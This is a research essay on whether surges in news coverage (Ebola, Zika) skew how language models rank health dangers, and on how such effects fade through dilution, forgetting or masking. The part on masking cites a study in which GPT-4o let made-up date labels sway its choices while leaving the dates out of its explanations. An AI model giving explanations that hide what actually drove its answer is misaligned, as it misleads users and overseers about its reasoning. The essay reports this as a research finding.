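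The models' training dates suit a study of both surges. The 2013 models predate the Ebola epidemic, the 2014 models include the scare in the United States that October, and the 2016 models are the first to include the whole Zika surge. He and colleagues added web pages from Common Crawl starting with the 2013 models, and prediction error fell sharply. The 2013 models are therefore a better baseline for Ebola than the 2012 models, which were trained on a different mix of sources.

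"Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models" tested its ChronoBERT models for leakage, meaning training text from after a model's cutoff, by having each model name the president who took office after each of six elections between 1992 and 2024. No model named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. The 2020 model correctly gave Trump for 2024, but he was the sitting president in 2020 and an easy guess. This test would catch a large leak, but probably not a few misdated articles.

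The results also include a possible salience effect. The 2012 model answered "Obama" for all six elections, including 1992, which the 2011 and 2013 models both got right. Barack Obama was running for re-election in 2012, so a year of campaign coverage may have made the model more likely to produce his name than those of earlier presidents. This is only one odd result among 26 models, but a salience effect could look like this in a model this small.

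He and colleagues later turned ChronoGPT into a series of chat models, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). They checked these models for leakage partly with sentences about major events. For the virus behind a public health crisis in 2003, the 2000 model gave Ebola, while the models from 2003 onwards correctly gave SARS.

Another sentence the models had to complete was about the world economy in 2020, and the correct ending was the coronavirus. Models with cutoffs before 2020 could only guess. Those from 2014 and 2015 answered "Spanish flu", those from 2016 to 2018 answered "Asian flu", and the 2019 model began to write "H1N1". None of them named Ebola or Zika, even though their training data ended during or soon after the surges in coverage of those diseases.

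This is only slight evidence against the first hypothesis, because a flu pandemic is a sensible guess for something that could disrupt the world economy, and Ebola could have become much more probable without ranking first. Post-training may also have hidden a change. Every model in the series trained on the same 425,000 examples of instructions and answers, which another model had screened to exclude anything from after 1999. Using the same examples removes one difference between the models, but He and colleagues suspect that it also weakened what each had learned from its own period.

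### Newer models and the problem of size

Several newer series cover the same years. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens. They wrote separate post-training data for every year, using almost exclusively words found in that year's documents. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. An older series, TiMaGPT, was trained on Wikipedia and news, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of models for historical Polish.

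| Series | Parameters | Yearly cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | Web pages, news, scientific papers |
| ChronoGPT, first version | 124 million | 1999–2024 | Web pages, news, scientific papers |
| TiMaGPT | Same size as the smallest GPT-2 | 2011–2022 | Wikipedia and news |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | Educational web pages |
| Kelly and colleagues | Up to 4 billion | Include 2013–2024 | Filtered web pages |

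TiMaGPT's training data probably had the highest share of news, so a surge in coverage should have its clearest effect on that model. DatedGPT was trained on the educational version of FineWeb, whose strict filter may have removed much of the Ebola coverage. But that collection is public, so researchers can count the mentions of Ebola and malaria in each year's text and compare the counts with the models' answers, although the text is grouped by the year it was crawled, not the year it was published.

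Larger period-limited models exist, but their cutoffs are far too early for Ebola or Zika. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, and Talkie-1930 has 13 billion. StoriesLM, a series of small models trained on news year by year from 1900, could show whether the sinking of the Titanic in 1912 changed how shipwrecks rank among other dangers.

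Researchers could give the model series that span 2014 and 2016 an unfinished sentence such as "The most serious threat to health in the world is" and track the probabilities the models assign to Ebola, Zika, malaria and heart disease from one cutoff to the next. They could make the same comparison with dangers that had no surge as they would for commercial models. They could also use models from 2017 onwards to check whether any effect fades, which they can't yet do for the Hondius.

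Small models may rank dangers poorly, though, because a good ranking requires knowing roughly how many people each danger kills. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, the DatedGPT chat models scored between 23% and 26%, no better than guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model from Kelly and colleagues did no better in the same comparison. A small model that doesn't know the death tolls may rely mostly on how often each danger's name appears in its training data. A salience effect found in DatedGPT could therefore be much smaller in a current chat model, or absent.

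The models answered 67% to 72% of a set of easy science questions correctly after Yan and colleagues showed them five worked examples, so they do have some knowledge. The method of questioning also makes a large difference. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930 beat all the modern models when researchers compared the probabilities of possible answers. When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie-1930 scored about 20 on knowledge questions and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Probabilities are the better measure for period-limited models, because a written list may mostly reflect the models' poor ability to write lists.

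Results from models trained on limited periods can still be very noisy. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested whether models remember if US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2%. It measured how often a model scored a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would produce 0.5. Some models that could not have known most of the answers still scored as high as 0.64, because their general associations with certain dates happened to match the economy. Similarly, a model with a 2013 training cutoff won't rank Ebola at random, so its own answers have to serve as the baseline instead of chance.

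Arunkumar and colleagues also compared each of five yearly models on quarters before and after its cutoff. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all five were within the margin of error of zero. The Ebola epidemic produced far more text than one quarter's growth figure, so its effect should be easier to detect. Two of the study's precautions would still be useful. The researchers subtracted the score a model gave when the document was replaced with "N/A", which removes a general preference for one answer. They also discarded any result that was inconsistent across three wordings of a question.

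### Telling a current model that it is 2014

It is much easier to tell a capable current model to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2013, then as if it ended in 2014. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the share of answers that respected the imaginary cutoff. The counterfactual questions were about something that an event after the cutoff had affected, but did not mention the event.

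| Model | Factual questions | Counterfactual questions | Counterfactual questions with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 51% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 62% | 61% |

A ranking of dangers is more like a counterfactual question, because the West African epidemic could affect where the model ranks Ebola even if the user doesn't mention it. Reasoning made answers to counterfactual questions worse, especially for GPT-4o, possibly because it led the model to recall more events from after the cutoff.

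Asai and colleagues raised the counterfactual scores to between 59% and 70% by having the model first state its cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts from before it. They also asked Llama about 900 historical events, with imaginary cutoffs up to nine years before each one. In 89.5% of cases, the model correctly answered that the event had not happened, compared with 72% under the plain instruction.

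A model can deny an event more easily than it can remove the event's influence on its answers. Scientists have known about Ebola since 1976, so a model imitating 2013 should still mention the disease, but with the weight it would have had before the epidemic. These tests don't show that a model can work out that weight. It might leave Ebola out because it associates the disease with 2014. Instructing it to answer as if it were 2014 could instead lead it to give Ebola too much weight, because the year is associated with the epidemic.

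Newer models may follow such instructions more closely than these three, but there is little sign that the problem is gone. Arunkumar and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026. In one, telling a model to ignore what it knew left a 52% gap between its behaviour and real ignorance. In the other, no modern model passed the first test of whether it could make economic forecasts from a false date. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that a model told the year is different rarely changes its verb tenses to match. Together, these findings make the method unsuitable for measuring a salience effect. At most, it could help researchers try out the wording of their questions.

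Training a small model is also relatively inexpensive. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. If renting one costs $2 an hour, that is $4,000 per model. Training five models with a 2013 cutoff and five with a 2014 cutoff would cost about $40,000, and the repeated runs would show how much the answers vary by chance. For another $20,000, researchers could train five more on the 2014 text with the Ebola articles removed, which would separate the effect of the coverage from everything else that changed that year.

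## Whether the effect fades in later models

A salience effect could shrink from one model version to the next for three reasons. If a developer trains each new model from scratch on a larger collection of text, the articles from a surge become a smaller part of it (dilution). If the developer trains an existing model further on newer text, the model may lose some of what it learned before (forgetting). And a more capable model may rely more on death statistics when it ranks dangers, which would hide the effect without removing it (masking).

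Dilution should cause a slow decline that levels off. Forgetting could cause a faster one, depending on how much old text the developer mixes into each update. Masking would cause a sudden drop when a better model comes out, and it would affect old and recent surges alike.

### Dilution in a growing collection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surge produces one million documents about a disease that people had hardly written about before. If the whole collection has ten billion documents, the disease's share is 0.010%. A few years later the collection has grown to fifteen billion, including 100,000 later documents about the disease:

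1,100,000 / 15,000,000,000 = 0.0073%

The disease's share of the collection has fallen by about a quarter but is still far above its starting level, which was close to zero. If the collection kept growing in the same way, the share would halve only when the total reached about 27 billion documents, and it would never fall below 0.002%, the disease's share of the newly added text.

The effect on rankings could be smaller still. In the earlier formula for paired choices, which used an invented weight of 0.3 for mentions, this loss of share would lower the odds of choosing the disease over a steady cause of death by only 9%. A study of a few models could not detect a change that small. If models respond to the absolute number of articles rather than their share, dilution would have no effect.

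Real collections may dilute a surge even more slowly because crawlers keep returning to old pages. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30–40% of the web addresses in the Common Crawl snapshots it used had not appeared in earlier snapshots. Where a collection keeps the repeat copies, as FineWeb does, old articles from a surge keep adding to the disease's count as the collection grows.

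The mix of sites in a collection also changes over time. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) sorted Common Crawl data by month in *TiC-LM*. The shares of news sites and Wikipedia in that data dropped sharply in 2017. The same amount of news coverage could therefore have left more text in the 2016 snapshots than in the 2018 ones.

### Forgetting during further training

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers have good reason to update an existing one. Li and colleagues tested how much a model forgets through repeated updates. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on web text from May 2013, then updated it on 113 later snapshots of the web in order, ending in July 2024. Each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

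After the updates, they measured the model's prediction error on pages from every month that they had kept out of training. They compared it with a model trained from scratch on all the months together:

regret = loss of the updated model − loss of the model trained from scratch

Positive regret means the updated model predicts the text less well. The table shows the averages for two ways of updating. One used only new text, and the other used half new and half old text, a technique called replay.

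| Text in each update | News from the latest month | News from earlier months | All web text from earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.001 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Half new, half old | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Without replay, the model predicted the latest news as well as the model trained from scratch, but its perplexity on older news was about 7% higher. This gap became large after a few years of updates. Replay prevented more than 90% of it for news, even though by the hundredth snapshot an update contained only about 15 million tokens from each earlier month.

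If a developer replays old text evenly, the model keeps training on text from the month of the surge, so that month's influence should decline more like it would under dilution. Replay also makes updating a more attractive alternative to retraining. When Li and colleagues combined replay with progressively smaller parameter adjustments, the updated model roughly matched a series of models retrained every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

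The 7% figure doesn't measure how much of a salience effect would disappear. Some of what the model lost may have been the formatting and style of old web pages. On a separate test of names in Wikipedia passages, models did about as well whether they were updated with or without replay, even on passages that had not changed. The models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia best years after training on that month's crawl, perhaps because later crawls contained the same facts.

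Öncel and colleagues measured question answering instead of prediction error. They further trained six open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on educational web pages from after the models' cutoffs, then tested them on questions a program had generated from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from before their cutoffs, although nobody had deliberately added old text. The researchers think the revisited pages acted as replay.

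The models lost many correct answers, which the averages don't show. On true/false questions about older news, they went from right to wrong on 8.5% to 13.1% of the questions and from wrong to right on 7.7% to 26.0%. Some of these changes probably came from guessing, which is right half the time. Across all the models and training settings, a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained.

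When a model is trained further, the knowledge it keeps depends on what older text is replayed during that training. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on facts that change over time. When the training included the history of those facts, accuracy on questions about past years rose from 40% to 99%. For similar facts that the training left out, the model lost about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a method for choosing which old text to replay, and acknowledges that the method cannot protect knowledge missing from the text available to it.

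A developer who replays encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific papers in later training would keep showing the model Ebola's death tolls but few of the headlines about it. The model might then mention Ebola less often while still knowing how many people it killed.

Developers can have the old model write the text for replay. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this eliminated forgetting. But a model that mentions Ebola too often would presumably also do so in that text. The next version could then inherit the salience effect even if the developer had deleted every article from 2014.

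### Public attention and accumulated text

Public attention to past events usually fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes earlier research that found this pattern in citations of scientific papers and patents, and in online attention to songs, films and biographies. A sum of two exponentials fits the yearly data:

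attention after t years = C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt)

One term falls quickly as people stop talking about the subject, while the other falls slowly because books, articles and other records maintain some interest.

News coverage fades faster than this. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths and divided them into a short burst and a lasting baseline. On average, the burst fell below the baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. On Wikipedia, interest in air crashes falls at a similar pace.

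These curves show daily attention, but a model trains on accumulated text. In the curve fitted to the news, about three quarters of the mentions in the first 400 days come after the first month, because low daily coverage adds up over time. The share would probably be lower for an obscure virus, since public figures already had a baseline of coverage before they died. Even so, the rapid fall in public concern about Ebola after 2014 doesn't reliably indicate how quickly a salience effect would fade in models trained on all the accumulated text.

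### An effect hidden by better statistics

If the effect of an old surge is still present in later models but masked, it should reappear when researchers switch off a model's reasoning or ask it to choose between two dangers with almost equal tolls.

A model's stated reasons for its ranking are not enough to settle the question. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. They labelled the answers with made-up dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels.

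On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 label, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. Alibaba's Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. A model could likewise cite only deaths to explain a ranking that headlines had also influenced.

Old associations can also persist alongside newer information. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes preferred an outdated fact even though they could produce the current one when the question included a date. Similarly, a model might be able to state that an outbreak has ended but still rank the disease as if the outbreak were at its height.

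### Telling the causes apart

These preferences for outdated facts became more common from the smallest of the four models to the largest, but *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* does not attribute the trend to size, because the models also differed in training data, cutoff and tokenization. Any of these differences could also explain a fall in salience from one commercial version to the next.

Separating the causes requires changing one thing at a time. The table shows how each cause alone would change the salience effect of an old surge.

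| Comparison | Dilution | Forgetting | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same design trained from scratch on a smaller and a larger collection | Slightly weaker with the larger collection | No change | No change |
| One model before and after further training on new text | Does not apply | Weaker, unless the update includes enough old text | No change |
| The same model with and without reasoning | No difference | No difference | Stronger without reasoning |

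Li and colleagues come close to providing the first two comparisons. They trained a series of models from scratch with cutoffs that include May 2013, January 2015 and January 2017, so the Ebola scare falls between the first and second of these dates and the Zika surge between the second and third. The latest cutoff in the series is July 2024. They also updated other models month by month on the same web data, with and without replay.

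Researchers could use the published code to rebuild both series and then measure the probability each model assigns to "Ebola" or "Zika" in a sentence about serious health threats. In the models trained from scratch, a decline after the surge would suggest dilution, and a steeper decline in the models updated without replay would suggest forgetting. Masking should have little effect, since none of the models has had post-training or writes out its reasoning. The yearly ChronoGPT models don't allow this comparison because each one continues training from the previous year's model.

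Comparing an old surge with a recent one is a useful check for commercial models. A developer's previous model may have shown a salience effect for a danger whose coverage surged just before that model's cutoff, while the new model shows a much smaller effect for the same danger. If the new model's effect is equally small for a similar surge just before its own cutoff, the likeliest explanation is that it uses statistics better. If the effect is small only for the older surge, dilution or forgetting is more likely. This comparison requires two surges of about the same size and kind, which may be hard to find.

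### Live search and the next surge

When an assistant can search the web, the next surge in news coverage can affect its answers through the search results, even if the effect of an earlier surge has faded in later versions of the model.

AI search services tend to cite recent pages. For questions about consumer products, *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's results with the pages that three AI search services cited. For electronics, the median age of the cited pages was 62 to 90 days, compared with 130 for Google. For cars, it was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493. The researchers could not find a date for many of the pages, including more than half of Google's results about cars.

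A larger study, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), found that the median age of cited pages was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. The age of cited pages also depends on the question. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive questions were less than a month old, compared with 32% overall. Asking for "the biggest health threats right now" would therefore probably bring up more outbreak news than asking which diseases kill the most people.

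Models may also favour the newer pages among those they retrieve. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning* (2024), Chiang and Lee gave models two conflicting web pages and found that swapping the pages' publication times could change most models' answers.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this with invented dates. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query. They then dated the top passage 1926, the next one 1927 and so on, up to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again. The new top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than the original ten, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

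The dates covered 99 years, so even a shift of 4.8 years is modest. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have made them newer on average. The passages in places 11 to 20 are better evidence because they could have become older or newer. They became newer on average for every model, but by less than a year.

In another test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They added the date 1980 to the passage a model preferred and 2025 to the other. The model then switched its choice in 9% to 25% of cases. Larger models switched less often than smaller ones from the same developer. But the researchers did not also test the pairs with the dates swapped, so some switches may have happened because adding any date changed the prompt.

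Marioriyad and colleagues did swap their labels, so their results are stronger evidence that models prefer text labelled as new. But their dates were 75 years apart, and a reader has good reason to distrust a medical answer from 1950. Neither study shows how much a model would favour last week's article over last year's. Most of the models tested are one or two generations old.

Models don't prefer recent sources in every task. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), most of the models cited older scientific papers than human authors did, especially when contrasting one finding with another, where the gap for GPT-5.1 was 2.8 years. One possible reason is that older papers have had more time to accumulate mentions in training data.

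Search results may change a model's ranking less when the model already knows the subject well. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o search excerpts and had it rank well-known products or little-known ones, such as local law firms. They swapped the names of two items throughout the excerpts. Items moved by an average of 2.6 places in the well-known lists and 4.6 in the little-known ones. On average, 16% of the items in the well-known lists did not appear in any excerpt, so the model must have supplied them from its training.

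If the same holds for dangers, malaria and heart disease would keep fairly stable positions on a model's list, while the rank of a new outbreak would depend heavily on that day's pages. The evidence for this is limited, because shuffling the excerpts moved items almost as far as swapping the names did. Much of the movement in both lists may have come from instability in the model's answers.

A surge also fills search results with many versions of one story. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Twenty posts about a frightening outbreak might therefore outweigh one page of WHO statistics, at least when the two conflict.

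Search can also correct a ranking, since it may find current death tolls that the model never learned. Its influence should fade much faster than the influence of training data. When news sites cover the outbreak less, new searches return fewer pages about it, so an effect that comes only from search could disappear within weeks, much as public attention does.

Researchers could test this with one model instead of several with different cutoffs. They could ask it the same questions every day from the start of a surge until several months after it, once with search on and once with it off. Because the model stays the same, neither dilution nor forgetting could explain a change in its answers. If the researchers also saved the pages the model retrieved, they could remove the outbreak stories and ask again to see how far those stories had raised the danger's rank.
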